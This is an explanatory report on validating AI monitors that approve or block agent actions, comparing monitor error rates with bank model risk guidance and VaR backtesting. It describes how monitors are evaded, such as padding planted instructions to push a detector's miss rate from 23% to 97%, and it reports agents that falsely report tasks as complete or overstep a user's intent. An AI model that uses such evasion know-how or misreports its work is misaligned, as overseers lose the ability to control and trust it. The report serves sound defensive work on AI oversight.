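# Validating the AI monitors that decide what other AI systems may do

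## What an AI monitor does and what validating one means

An AI monitor is a learned system that inspects another AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and returns a verdict or a score. Developers rely on monitors because AI agents take more actions than people can check. An agent is a language model connected to tools such as a command line, a web browser or a mail account, and a single task may take hundreds of actions. Asking a person to approve each one works badly. Users of Claude Code, the coding agent of the US company Anthropic, accept 93% of the permission prompts they see, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and over time many stop reading them closely. In August 2026 the company replaced those prompts with a monitor by default on several of its plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a classifier that targets actions that are irreversible,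 destructive or directed outside the user's own environment.

A gate is the point where a monitor's verdict determines whether an action or answer goes ahead. A monitor's errors at a gate can let harmful commands run or stop useful ones. Validating a monitor means checking, before and during use, that it does what this job requires, and finding the limits beyond which it does not.

### Four kinds of monitor

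The simplest design is a trained classifier. Developers collect examples, label each one acceptable or not, and adjust a model until its output matches the labels. Guard models such as Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard are language models tuned to read a written policy and output "safe" or "unsafe". They tend to be limited to the categories they were trained on. For example, the guard models tested in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) had no category for prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a web page or file that an agent will read.

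An ordinary language model can do the same job without special training if the operator writes suitable instructions. The operator puts the conversation or action into a prompt, asks whether it breaks the rules, and reads the answer. Meta's AlignmentCheck gives a model the user's original request and a record of what the agent has done, and the model judges whether the newest step serves an aim the user never gave. Claude Code's approval "classifier" is also a prompted language model. The operator can change such a monitor's rules just by editing the prompt, but running one is expensive. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) estimates that checking every interaction with a comparably capable model could double the cost of the service.

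Activation probes avoid most of that expense. As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, its activations, for each token (a word or piece of a word). A probe is a small model that takes those numbers as its input. The simplest version multiplies each token's activations $x_j$ by a learned list of weights $w$ and averages over the $n$ tokens:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

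The monitored model already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings shaped the probes the company now runs in its Gemini models. A single harmful passage in a very long document hardly changes an average over tokens, so some of their designs use the highest token score instead. They also tried a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and a prompted language model classifies the uncertain ones. Sending about 8% of cases to the language model gave a lower error rate than either monitor alone, though the error bars were wide.

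These three designs all need someone to describe bad behaviour or collect examples of it first, whereas an anomaly detector needs only examples of normal behaviour. *Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) turns each run of an agent system into a graph of its steps and their dependencies, learns several clusters of normal runs, and scores a new run by its distance from the nearest cluster. Such a detector may catch an attack nobody has thought of. But distance from normal doesn't measure harm, so a legitimate but odd job can score high, and an agent that deletes the wrong files with an everyday command can score low.

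### Blocking and alerting

Monitors also differ in when they act. Kramár and colleagues screen a user's request. The probe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) produces a new harm score at every token, so an operator can intervene partway through an answer. Claude Code's classifier allows or blocks a command before it runs. Zhang and colleagues' detector can score a run after each step or only once the run is over, when it is too late to stop it.

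A monitor that only alerts does not block actions. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) studies detectors that score the record of a finished session and, if they raise an alert, send the session to an analyst. By the time such a detector catches a hijacked agent, the agent may already have done damage. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) classes monitoring as detection and escalation, which reduces risk only if the signal reliably triggers a timely response. One product can include both kinds of monitor. Claude Code has a classifier that denies actions and a separate probe that looks for planted instructions and only adds a warning to what the agent reads.

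A validator first needs to know what happens after the monitor gives a verdict. A false alert takes a few minutes of an analyst's time, but a false block stops legitimate work, so a monitor that is good enough to raise alerts may be a nuisance if it can also block actions.

### The two error rates and the threshold

Deciding whether a monitor's verdict is wrong requires a ground truth, an independent standard for whether each action is acceptable. Two rates measure a monitor's errors against that standard. The miss rate is the share of unacceptable actions that it lets through, which researchers call the false-negative rate. The false-block rate is the share of acceptable actions that it blocks, which they call the false-positive rate. If a monitor only raises alerts, the same definitions apply to flagging instead of blocking.

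Most monitors return a score, and an operator picks a threshold above which the monitor blocks. Because the scores of acceptable and unacceptable actions overlap, lowering the threshold blocks more of both, and raising it blocks fewer of both. Reducing both missed bad actions and wrongly blocked good ones requires a monitor that separates the two groups better. A judge that answers only yes or no has the same trade-off, set by the wording of its instructions. For example, Anthropic tuned the first stage of its classifier by instructing it to "err on the side of blocking". Editing such an instruction amounts to changing the threshold, so it should go through the same checks.

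Researchers often summarise a monitor over all possible thresholds with a figure called AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad action scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. A perfect monitor gets 1 and a coin toss gets 0.5. It is a poor guide to how a gate will perform. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a probe on agents exposed to planted instructions and measured an AUROC of 0.922. At the threshold meant to hold false alarms to 5%, the same probe detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. (Gao had fixed 40 such cases in advance as the minimum for a firm conclusion, so the result is a warning more than a measurement.)

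Calibration has two meanings in this field. Scores are calibrated if they can be used as probabilities, so that about three in ten of all actions scored 0.3 are bad. Calibrating a threshold means choosing it from data so that an error rate stays within a set limit. Zhang and colleagues do this by setting the threshold at a high percentile of the scores of normal runs.

Two further quantities describe the monitor's setting rather than the monitor itself. The base rate is the share of inspected actions that should be blocked. Coverage is the share of consequential actions that reach the monitor. Claude Code, for instance, lets an agent edit files inside the user's project without calling the classifier. If a monitor stops 80 of the 100 harmful actions that reach it, and another 25 bypass it, it stops only 64% of the total.

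### One million actions

Suppose agents take 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 should be blocked, and the monitor has a miss rate of 20% and a false-block rate of 0.5%. It stops 80 of the bad actions and lets 20 through. It also blocks about 5,000 of the 999,900 acceptable actions, so about 1.6% of its roughly 5,080 blocks are correct.

Nothing has malfunctioned here. Acceptable actions are so much more common that even a small error rate among them swamps the real catches, and people who judge the monitor by its error rates alone commit what psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. For a base rate $b$, miss rate $m$ and false-block rate $f$, the share of blocks that are right, known as precision, is

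$$\text{precision} = \frac{b(1-m)}{b(1-m) + (1-b)f}$$

The results depend on the monitor's threshold. The first and third rows below show the same monitor at a lower and a higher threshold, again with invented rates.

| Threshold | Miss rate | False-block rate | Bad actions stopped | Acceptable actions blocked | Blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 10% | 2% | 90 | about 20,000 | 0.4% |
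| As above | 20% | 0.5% | 80 | about 5,000 | 1.6% |
| Higher | 40% | 0.05% | 60 | about 500 | 10.7% |

Which row is best depends on how much disruption a wrongful block causes. If the agent just tries another way, 5,000 retries may be acceptable in exchange for averting 80 accidents. If a person must spend two minutes on every block, handling the blocks in the middle row takes about 170 hours. It also matters whether false alarms are counted per action or per task because, as Gao points out, they accumulate over a task. At 0.5% per action, a task of 100 actions has a 39% chance of at least one wrongful block, assuming the errors are independent.

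On a test set in which half the actions are bad, the same monitor, with the same two error rates, has a precision of 99.4%. Test sets roughly like this are normal. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors for agents and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases. They calculated that one of their own detectors, with an AUROC of 0.879, would raise twelve false alerts for every true one at a 2% attack rate.

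Even the false-block rate depends on which acceptable actions the testers included. That detector flagged 12% of ordinary sessions and 39% of "hard negatives", acceptable sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. A security company's legitimate traffic may consist largely of hard negatives.

A tester could pick a realistic base rate and report precision at that rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses 8% and counts a monitor as informative if it misses at most 25% of bad cases and at least 70% of its flags are correct. None of the models it covers passed. The 8% was taken from the frequency of malicious user requests because nobody had the figure for misbehaving models. The invented monitor above would pass easily at 8%, with a precision of 93%, but 98% of its blocks would be mistaken if one action in ten thousand were bad.

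### Why monitors are hard to validate

The false-block rate is fairly easy to measure because acceptable actions are plentiful. The miss rate is harder to measure because misses are rare. In the example, the monitor allows about 995,000 actions, of which 20 are misses, so a reviewer sampling allowed actions at random would read about 50,000 for each miss found. Even if reviewers found all 100 bad actions, 20 misses would be compatible with a true miss rate of about 13% to 29%. Anthropic could draw on its own employees' sessions but had only 52 real examples for its main test of this kind.

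Testers fill the gap with synthetic cases, but a classifier can score well on these by learning how they were generated. Abbasi and colleagues trained a simple word-frequency classifier on one synthetic benchmark, where it reached an AUROC of 0.999. It scored 0.520 on a second benchmark, hardly better than chance. It had learned the templates of the program that wrote the training data, and its strongest clue that a session was harmless was the token "2026".

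A monitor's measured miss rate also depends on which actions reviewers count as bad. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" of a code repository, and the agent started deleting branches on the shared server. Anthropic treats this as an action to block, because the user may have meant only the local copies, but another reviewer could reasonably say the agent did what the user asked. Zhang and colleagues give inconsistent labels between deployments as one reason for training only on normal runs. If reviewers relabel ten of the 20 misses in the example as acceptable, the miss rate falls from 20% to 11% even though the monitor has not changed.

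A gate also limits the evidence about its own accuracy, because nobody learns what a blocked action would have done and few people look closely at allowed ones. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains that the evaluation data come from the decision system under study. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes a closely related problem in medicine, verification bias, in which a diagnostic test's accuracy is known only for patients whom doctors chose to examine further. An operator who reviews only blocked actions can calculate the monitor's precision but not its miss rate. Waiting for complaints is no substitute for reviewing allowed actions. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) documents agents that report a task complete when the state of the system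 shows it has failed. Language models acting as judges were poor at catching this, with an AUROC no higher than 0.65 on one of the two benchmarks.

A validator's findings may not remain true. Ziosi and colleagues warn that monitoring signals can degrade as models and users change together. Probes are especially vulnerable to this because retraining the monitored model can alter the activations they take as input.

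Finally, some of the traffic comes from people trying to get past the monitor. Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters of padding to the planted text in each attack, and one detector's miss rate rose from 23% to 97%. They did not check whether the padded attacks would still have fooled an agent, so the result is only about the detector's scores. Only one of the eleven evaluations in their audit had tested attackers who adapt to the detector, and Kramár and colleagues concede that their improvements do little against such attackers. A miss rate measured on past attacks is best read as a lower bound on the miss rate against someone who has studied the monitor.

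Banks have faced a version of this problem for much longer. They also rely on models for consequential decisions, such as how much a trading desk stands to lose or which payments look like money laundering, and they bear the cost when a model is wrong. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) therefore extends model risk management, the discipline banks use for these models, to AI agents. Supervisors have published guidance on the discipline, most recently the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Some of its failures are also publicly documented in detail, and AI monitoring mostly lacks such a record so far. The discipline does not fit AI monitors perfectly. As *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) observes, bank validation largely assumes that an approved model will give stable outputs between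 periodic reviews, but the operator of an AI monitor may face a new model or a new attack long before the next review is due.

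## How bank supervisors tell banks to manage model risk

Three federal agencies supervise banks in the United States: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). In April 2011 the first two jointly issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, in which they asked banks to treat their models as a source of risk in themselves. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve number. The FDIC adopted the guidance in 2017. On April 17, 2026 all three agencies replaced it with a much shorter text, SR 26-2.

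Both texts address banks, so AI developers have no duty to follow either. They are still useful for validating an AI monitor because they set out what to check in a model whose output is used to make decisions. SR 11-7 has far more detail about tests, but SR 26-2 is the current position. The terms can be confusing because the agencies would call an AI monitor a "model" and use "ongoing monitoring" to mean a bank's continuing checks on its own models.

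### Model risk and materiality

SR 11-7 defines a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. For example, a credit-scoring model uses an applicant's financial history to estimate how likely they are to default, and the bank declines the loan if the estimate is above a cutoff. An AI monitor with a score and a threshold works the same way.

Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on a model's output. The Federal Reserve and OCC gave two main causes: errors in the model, and the use of a sound model for something it doesn't suit. Both texts therefore call for development to start from a clear statement of purpose, and SR 26-2 recommends further analysis before a bank extends a model beyond its original use. Misuse is easy to overlook in a monitor. If an operator uses a classifier tuned to spot harmful chat requests to screen an agent's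 file commands, it could work as designed and still miss most of the harmful ones.

The agencies narrowed the definition of model risk in 2026. SR 11-7 counted poor decisions and damage to a bank's reputation among the harms, whereas SR 26-2 refers only to "adverse financial consequences". The older definition suits monitors better. If a monitor lets an agent leak a stranger's data, the operator may lose little money, so a validator who counted only the operator's losses would rate the monitor as low-risk.

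In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies say that how much checking a model needs depends on its materiality and its inherent risk. Materiality has two parts, exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the bank's decisions depend on the model's output. Banks can often measure exposure, for instance by the size of the loan portfolio. Purpose is what the model is for, and models that help to meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk generally count as riskier. Inherent risk comes from the model's complexity, its assumptions and the quality of its data.

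For a monitor, exposure would be the number of consequential actions that depend on its verdict and the damage each could do. Purpose would include whether it blocks actions or only alerts. Both can change without any change to the monitor's code, so its materiality can jump too. When Anthropic turned on Claude Code's classifier by default in August 2026, the classifier's exposure rose even if nobody had edited it. Under SR 26-2, a bank need do little more with an immaterial model than list it, track its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. Switching a monitor from alerting to blocking is clearly such a condition.

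### The three parts of validation

Both texts divide validation into the same three parts. One is conceptual soundness, which means whether a model's design, assumptions and data suit its purpose. Validators read the developers' evidence and then run their own tests. SR 11-7 recommends sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs slightly and checking whether the output changes more than it should. The detector that missed nearly all of Abbasi and colleagues' padded attacks would have failed such a test, and so would their word-frequency classifier, which relied on irrelevant tokens. Neither problem shows up in an average score on the developers' own test set.

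When no theory explains why a model should work, as is normal for neural networks, SR 26-2 accepts that other assessments may be more practical, such as interpretability measures or benchmarking. Interpretability measures estimate what drives an output. Benchmarking means running a second model on the same cases and investigating where the two disagree. SR 11-7 warns that close agreement can give a bank false comfort. This warning is particularly relevant to language-model judges, since two judges built on the same underlying model will probably share many of its blind spots.

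Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what happened, such as which borrowers eventually repaid. The best-known form is backtesting, which compares forecasts with outcomes from a period that the developers did not use to build the model. For changes to a model, SR 11-7 also describes parallel outcomes analysis, in which the bank tests the original and adjusted models against the same outcomes. If the adjusted model does no better, it probably needs more work before it replaces the original. An operator could test a monitor's new threshold or instructions the same way, by letting the new version score live traffic while the old one still makes the decisions.

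Outcome data is harder to get for a monitor than for most bank models because of the selective labels problem. Lenders have the same problem with applicants they turned down, but they can see whether the loans they grant are repaid. The practical substitute for outcome data is to have people label random samples of both allowed and blocked actions. Under SR 11-7, a bank whose model lacks data should record the gap, tell senior managers and users about it, and add compensating controls. For an agent, one such control might be to require human approval for the kinds of action that the tests did not cover.

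The third part is ongoing monitoring, in which banks check whether a model still works well as their products, clients and markets change. In SR 11-7 this includes process verification, which checks that the inputs are complete and accurate, that only approved people can alter the code, and that a log records every change. Measuring an AI monitor's coverage belongs under process verification, because an action that never reaches the monitor is a missing input.

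SR 11-7 also tells banks to study overrides, the cases in which someone ignores or reverses a model's output. A high override rate is often a sign that a model needs revision, but that rule doesn't apply directly to a gate. In the earlier example of one million actions, perfectly informed users would overrule about 98% of the blocks even though the monitor was working as specified. A validator should compare the override rate with the rate expected at the monitor's threshold and investigate any difference. If users in that example overruled only half the blocks, they might be giving up on legitimate work.

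SR 11-7 called for a review of every model at least once a year, while SR 26-2 sets no fixed interval and lets the timing depend on factors such as how often the model changes. The newer approach is better for AI monitors, provided that operators treat each new agent version, tool or published attack as a reason to test again.

SR 26-2 mentions overlays, adjustment and redevelopment as possible responses when a model has deteriorated. An overlay is a temporary correction to a model that the bank knows to be deficient. SR 11-7 was firmer about serious defects found by validators. The bank was to keep the model out of use, or allow it only under very tight constraints, until the developers had fixed the defects.

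### Inventories, shared weaknesses and vendors

SR 11-7 asked banks to keep a firm-wide inventory of models in use, in development and recently retired. Each entry was to include details such as the model's purpose, its inputs and outputs, any limits on its use, the people responsible and the dates of completed and planned validations. Any variation that warranted separate validation got its own entry. By that standard, an AI monitor that runs in three products with a different threshold in each might need three entries, and an edit to a prompted judge's instructions might require another. SR 26-2 describes the inventory only as a "common industry practice" and leaves its contents largely to the bank.

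The inventory also helps a bank to see its aggregate risk, the risk from its models taken together. Models can depend on each other's outputs, or rest on the same data and assumptions and so fail at the same time. This matters a great deal for AI monitors because operators often stack them and count on the second to catch what the first lets through. Suppose each of two monitors has a miss rate $m$, and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$. The share of bad actions that gets past both is

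$$m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m)$$

If two monitors each miss 20% of bad actions and their misses are independent, 4% of bad actions get past both. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, that rises to 12%, and with a correlation of 1 the second monitor catches nothing that the first misses. Validating each monitor separately would not reveal this correlation, so someone has to run both on the same test cases and count the bad actions that both miss.

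Many banks buy their models, and vendors often keep the code and training data secret. The Federal Reserve and OCC still expected each bank to validate its own use of a purchased model. They expected the bank to ask the vendor for development evidence, test results and known limitations, to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking where it couldn't inspect the model, and to analyse the model's performance against the bank's own outcomes. The bank also needed a plan in case the vendor withdrew the product. SR 26-2 keeps this principle but states it more briefly.

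A company whose staff use Claude Code is in a similar position, since Anthropic supplies both the agent and the classifier that approves its actions. Anthropic's published error rates come from its own traffic, and the customer's repositories and habits may be quite different. A supplier can also change a hosted monitor without any action by the customer. The agencies are now revising their advice on suppliers in general. They proposed new guidance in September 2026 (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026) and extended the comment period in November.

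### Effective challenge, and how much independence it needs

This work is useless if nobody acts on the findings. The agencies call criticism that leads to changes "effective challenge". In SR 11-7 it depends on incentives, competence and influence, meaning that critics need a reason to find faults, the skill to find them and enough standing to get the model changed. SR 26-2 instead lists expertise, independence and organisational standing, which is nearly the same.

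SR 11-7 also explains why feedback from a model's users is not enough to validate it. Users seldom object to errors that work in their favour, and they focus on what affects their own results. The problem is especially bad for AI monitors, because a developer whose command is wrongly blocked will complain within minutes, but no one complains about a harmful action that went through unnoticed. An operator who tunes a monitor on user feedback will therefore tend to raise the threshold for blocking, which increases the miss rate, so someone other than the users has to make the case for reducing misses.

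The wording on who should validate a model changed in 2026. Under SR 11-7, validators were generally supposed to be people who neither developed nor used the model and had no stake in whether it passed. They were to have explicit authority to challenge developers and escalate their findings, and risk-control staff were to have authority to restrict a model's use. Under SR 26-2, the quality of validation depends on "the rigor and effectiveness of the review rather than on organizational structure". The law firm Orrick concludes in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) that the agencies have de-emphasised independence.

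SR 26-2 differs less from the 2011 guidance on validator independence than it first appears to. The 2011 text already allowed developers to do some validation work themselves if an independent party reviewed it critically, and it said that independence "should be judged by actions and outcomes". SR 26-2 still requires "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity" for effective challenge. The main loss is a sentence in the 2011 guidance that explicitly backed bank validators' power to restrict a model, which has no equivalent in SR 26-2. Independence is a more pressing problem for AI developers, because the outsiders who assess their systems often work on terms that the developer sets.

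### What happens to a bank that ignores the guidance

SR 11-7 was guidance too, but the agencies wrote it in terms of what banks "should" do and referred to their "supervisory expectations". SR 26-2 contains no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank simply for departing from it. A footnote preserves the agencies' power to act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor model risk management. So an examiner who finds an unvalidated model can no longer object simply because the bank skipped the validation, and would have to show that the bank's practice was illegal, unsafe or unsound.

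The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The earlier figure was $1 billion, according to Orrick. On the day they issued SR 26-2, the agencies also withdrew several related documents, including a 2021 statement on models used to detect money laundering.

The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for supervisors to criticize banks, saying the policies could obstruct oversight of risks from AI (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

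### Which AI monitors would fall in scope

SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to produce numerical estimates. This definition excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic rules. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", but keeps other AI models in scope.

The agencies have not discussed AI monitors, so what follows is an inference from the wording of their guidance. A trained classifier that returns a harm score is probably in scope, and so is an anomaly detector. A prompted language model that reads the same action and answers yes or no is probably out of scope because it is generative AI. A fixed list of forbidden commands is out of scope because it is a deterministic rule. Activation probes are harder to place because the probe itself is a small statistical model, though perhaps too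 simple to count as "complex", and its inputs come from inside a generative model. In a cascade that sends uncertain cases from a probe to a language model, the guidance might cover the probe but not the language model.

If that reading is right, a bank could move its gate outside the guidance's scope by replacing a trained classifier with a language-model judge, which is usually harder to validate. In practice the bank would gain little, since the guidance isn't enforceable and the footnote leaves banks responsible for finding suitable controls for whatever it excludes. But the distinction between the two kinds of model makes little sense as a guide to risk, because a wrongly approved payment costs the same whichever kind approved it.

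In November 2026 the OCC gave its own examiners a better test in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for reviewing banks' use of AI that sets no expectations for the banks themselves. (The title follows an executive order that renamed artificial intelligence, and the framework covers ordinary AI systems.) Under it, a bank may classify risk by the consequences of failure, how much agency the system is given and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting (OCC, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds that some model risk principles "may be instructive" for generative and agentic systems, with the frequency and independence of the work adapted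 to how fast the system changes.

More specific advice may follow. In April 2026 the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The request does not appear to have come out by the end of November. Regulators had already begun to raise AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September the umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers for examiners, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

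### The British alternative

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, took a broader view in its supervisory statement SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023). It took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks with permission to use internal models to calculate their regulatory capital. Its five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to mitigate model risk. The US text now treats independent validation as a matter of judgement, but SS1/23 makes it a principle of its own. Each bank must also make a named senior manager responsible for its framework.

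SS1/23 also defines a model more broadly. The output may be qualitative, and the statement does not exclude generative AI. Banks should also consider applying the relevant parts to important rule-based methods that are not models. A language-model judge and a trained classifier doing the same job would probably both count as models under this definition, though this too is an inference. The British scope combined with the detailed tests of SR 11-7 would be a better starting template for AI monitors than SR 26-2 alone.

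### The elements as questions about a monitor

The table restates each element as a question that a validator could put to an operator, with the evidence that would answer it.

| Element | Question about a monitor | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Model risk | Who suffers if the verdict is wrong, and is the monitor doing the job its developers built it for? | A written purpose, compared with the actions the gate now decides |
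| Materiality | How many consequential actions depend on the verdict, and does the monitor block or only alert? | Counts by type of action, with the worst damage one miss could do |
| Conceptual soundness | Can the monitor tell good from bad with the information it sees, or does it rely on irrelevant clues? | Tests that change length, wording or format but leave the harm unchanged |
| Outcomes analysis | What are the miss rate and false-block rate on real traffic at the current threshold? | Human labels on random samples of allowed and blocked actions |
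| Ongoing monitoring | Do those rates hold after a new agent version, tool or attack, and does every consequential action still reach the monitor? | Repeat tests after each change, override records and a measure of coverage |
| Effective challenge | Who outside the development team can get the threshold changed or the monitor withdrawn? | Past cases in which they did so |
| Model inventory | Which versions, instructions and thresholds are running, and where? | A current register with an owner and a validation date for each entry |
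| Aggregate risk | Do the operator's monitors miss the same actions? | The joint miss rate on one shared test set |
| Vendor models | Does a purchased monitor work on this operator's traffic, and will the operator know when it changes? | The operator's own test results, notices of changes and a fallback plan |

### The objection that validation became paperwork

Critics of the 2011 regime say that banks produced documents instead of finding faults, and there is some evidence for this. Orrick describes heavy spending on periodic validation cycles, documentation standards and organisational structures, and notes industry feedback that SR 11-7 "was being applied more prescriptively than intended", especially at small banks. The OCC partly agreed, and clarified in 2025 that community banks need not validate their models every year and that examiners would not criticise a bank solely for how often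 it did so if the schedule suited its risks (*OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks*). This evidence concerns cost and rigidity, and doesn't establish how often validations that followed the rules missed faults.

An AI developer still has reason to take the objection seriously. A forty-page report on a monitor can be out of date within weeks, and the engineers who wrote it could have spent that time collecting new attacks. A completed report may also make managers more confident in the monitor than the test data justify.

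Defenders of the discipline can reply that SR 11-7 judged validation partly by the problems reviewers identified and how managers responded, and never treated documents as the goal. It also suggested that a pattern of real changes to models could show a validator's influence. Some documentation is necessary, too. Without a record, a validator who takes over a monitor cannot know which cases the developers used to set its threshold, and a test on those same cases would prove very little.

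In 2026 the agencies responded by removing most of the prescriptions. That should reduce pointless work, but it also leaves validators with fewer rules to cite when a business unit wants to skip useful work. A developer of AI monitors could drop the annual calendar and the long report, but keep the detailed tests and the authority to restrict a model. It could then judge its validators by what they changed. If a year of reviews leaves a monitor's threshold, instructions and coverage unchanged, the monitor may be excellent, but more likely nobody was in a position to challenge it.

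## How banks test a risk model against what happened

Outcomes analysis is easiest when the outcome is measured every day, like a trading business's profit or loss. Banks compare each day's result with Value at Risk (VaR), a model's estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small, stated share of days. A bank that reports a one-day 99% VaR of $10 million expects to lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred.

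Since the late 1990s, supervisors have let banks with large trading businesses use their own VaR models to calculate how much capital they must hold against trading losses. A lower VaR means less capital, so a bank has an incentive to use a model that understates its risk. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that writes standards for national authorities to adopt, responded by tying each bank's capital requirement to how accurate its model had been.

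### Counting the bad days

The procedure, known as backtesting, comes from the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996):

1. At the end of each trading day, the bank calculates a one-day 99% VaR for the positions it holds.
2. A day later, it compares that figure with its profit or loss. A loss larger than the VaR is an "exception".
3. Every quarter, it counts the exceptions over the most recent twelve months, or about 250 trading days.
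4. The count puts the model in a green, yellow or red zone, which determines a multiplier.

The capital requirement is roughly the multiplier times the bank's average VaR over the previous 60 trading days, so a bank that moves from green to red must hold about a third more capital. A correct model should produce 2.5 exceptions a year on average. The last three columns of the table give the probability of each number of exceptions for a correct model and for two models that understate risk, where losses stay within the estimate on only 98% or 97% of days.

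| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Correct model | 98% model | 97% model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 6.7% | 17.7% | 10.9% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 2.7% | 14.8% | 13.8% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.0% | 10.5% | 14.9% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 0.3% | 6.5% | 14.0% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 0.1% | 3.6% | 11.6% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

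The multiplier works as an overlay, and the Committee chose its size to correct the model's apparent error. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the bank's reported 99% VaR is actually a 98% VaR. If profits and losses follow a normal distribution, the 99% figure is about 1.14 times the 98% figure, so the multiplier rises from 3 to about 3.4. An operator whose monitor misses too much could lower its threshold by an amount calculated in a similar way.

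In the yellow zone, the burden is on the bank to show that its model is sound. Whether its multiplier rises depends on what caused each exception. The higher multiplier should apply if an overseas office reported its positions wrongly, but the supervisor may waive it if markets suddenly became more volatile in a way that nearly every model would have failed to predict. In the red zone, the increase is close to automatic. A similar presumption would suit a gate. After an agreed number of misses, the operator would tighten the threshold unless the development team could explain why it shouldn't.

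The Committee urged banks to test their models against both actual and hypothetical profit or loss. A day's actual result includes fees and the results of trades made after the bank ran the model. The hypothetical result is what the bank would have gained or lost had its positions stayed the same overnight. The hypothetical result is a cleaner test of the calculation, but the actual result can show that a correct calculation fails to capture how the bank trades.

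### The limits of one year of data

The zones are wide because 250 days provide little evidence about an event that should happen on 1% of them. If each day has the same probability $p$ of an exception, independently of the others, the chance of exactly $k$ exceptions follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(k) = \binom{250}{k} p^k (1-p)^{250-k}$$

A correct model has $p = 0.01$ and a 10.8% chance of leaving the green zone through bad luck, by having five or more exceptions. A model with 98% coverage has twice as many exceptions as it should on average, but it still has a 43.9% chance of staying in the green zone.

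Moving the boundary reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, which keeps the 1996 probabilities, shows this with other cut-offs. If models failed after one exception, 91.9% of correct models would fail. If they failed after seven, only 1.4% of correct models would fail, but 76.4% of the 98% models would pass. The Committee rejected a single pass mark because of this trade-off. A validator faces the same trade-off as the monitor, except that the validator's false alarms are about models.

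Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, calculates that a bank reporting the 97% figure instead of the 99% figure would hold about 20% too little capital if its results were normally distributed, and 27% too little under a distribution with more extreme days.

A count also leaves out the size of each loss. A loss that exceeds the VaR by one dollar and one that exceeds it by a billion each count as one exception, although the Committee told supervisors to worry more about the second. The zones penalise only too many exceptions, so a bank can stay in the green zone by overstating its risk, though it must then hold more capital. An operator who counts only a monitor's misses gives its developers a similar incentive to make it block too much, which harms users.

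### Testing the count and the timing

Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, turned the count into a formal statistical test. If a bank has $x$ exceptions in $T$ days, the observed rate is $\hat{p} = x/T$, and the test statistic is

$$LR = 2\ln\left[\left(\frac{1-\hat{p}}{1-p}\right)^{T-x}\left(\frac{\hat{p}}{p}\right)^{x}\right]$$

The statistic is zero when the observed rate equals the promised rate $p$, and it grows as the observed rate moves further above or below $p$. In large samples, the statistic for a correct model exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so statisticians usually reject a model above that value. Over 250 days, six exceptions give 3.56 and seven give 5.50, so they would usually reject the model at seven exceptions but not at six.

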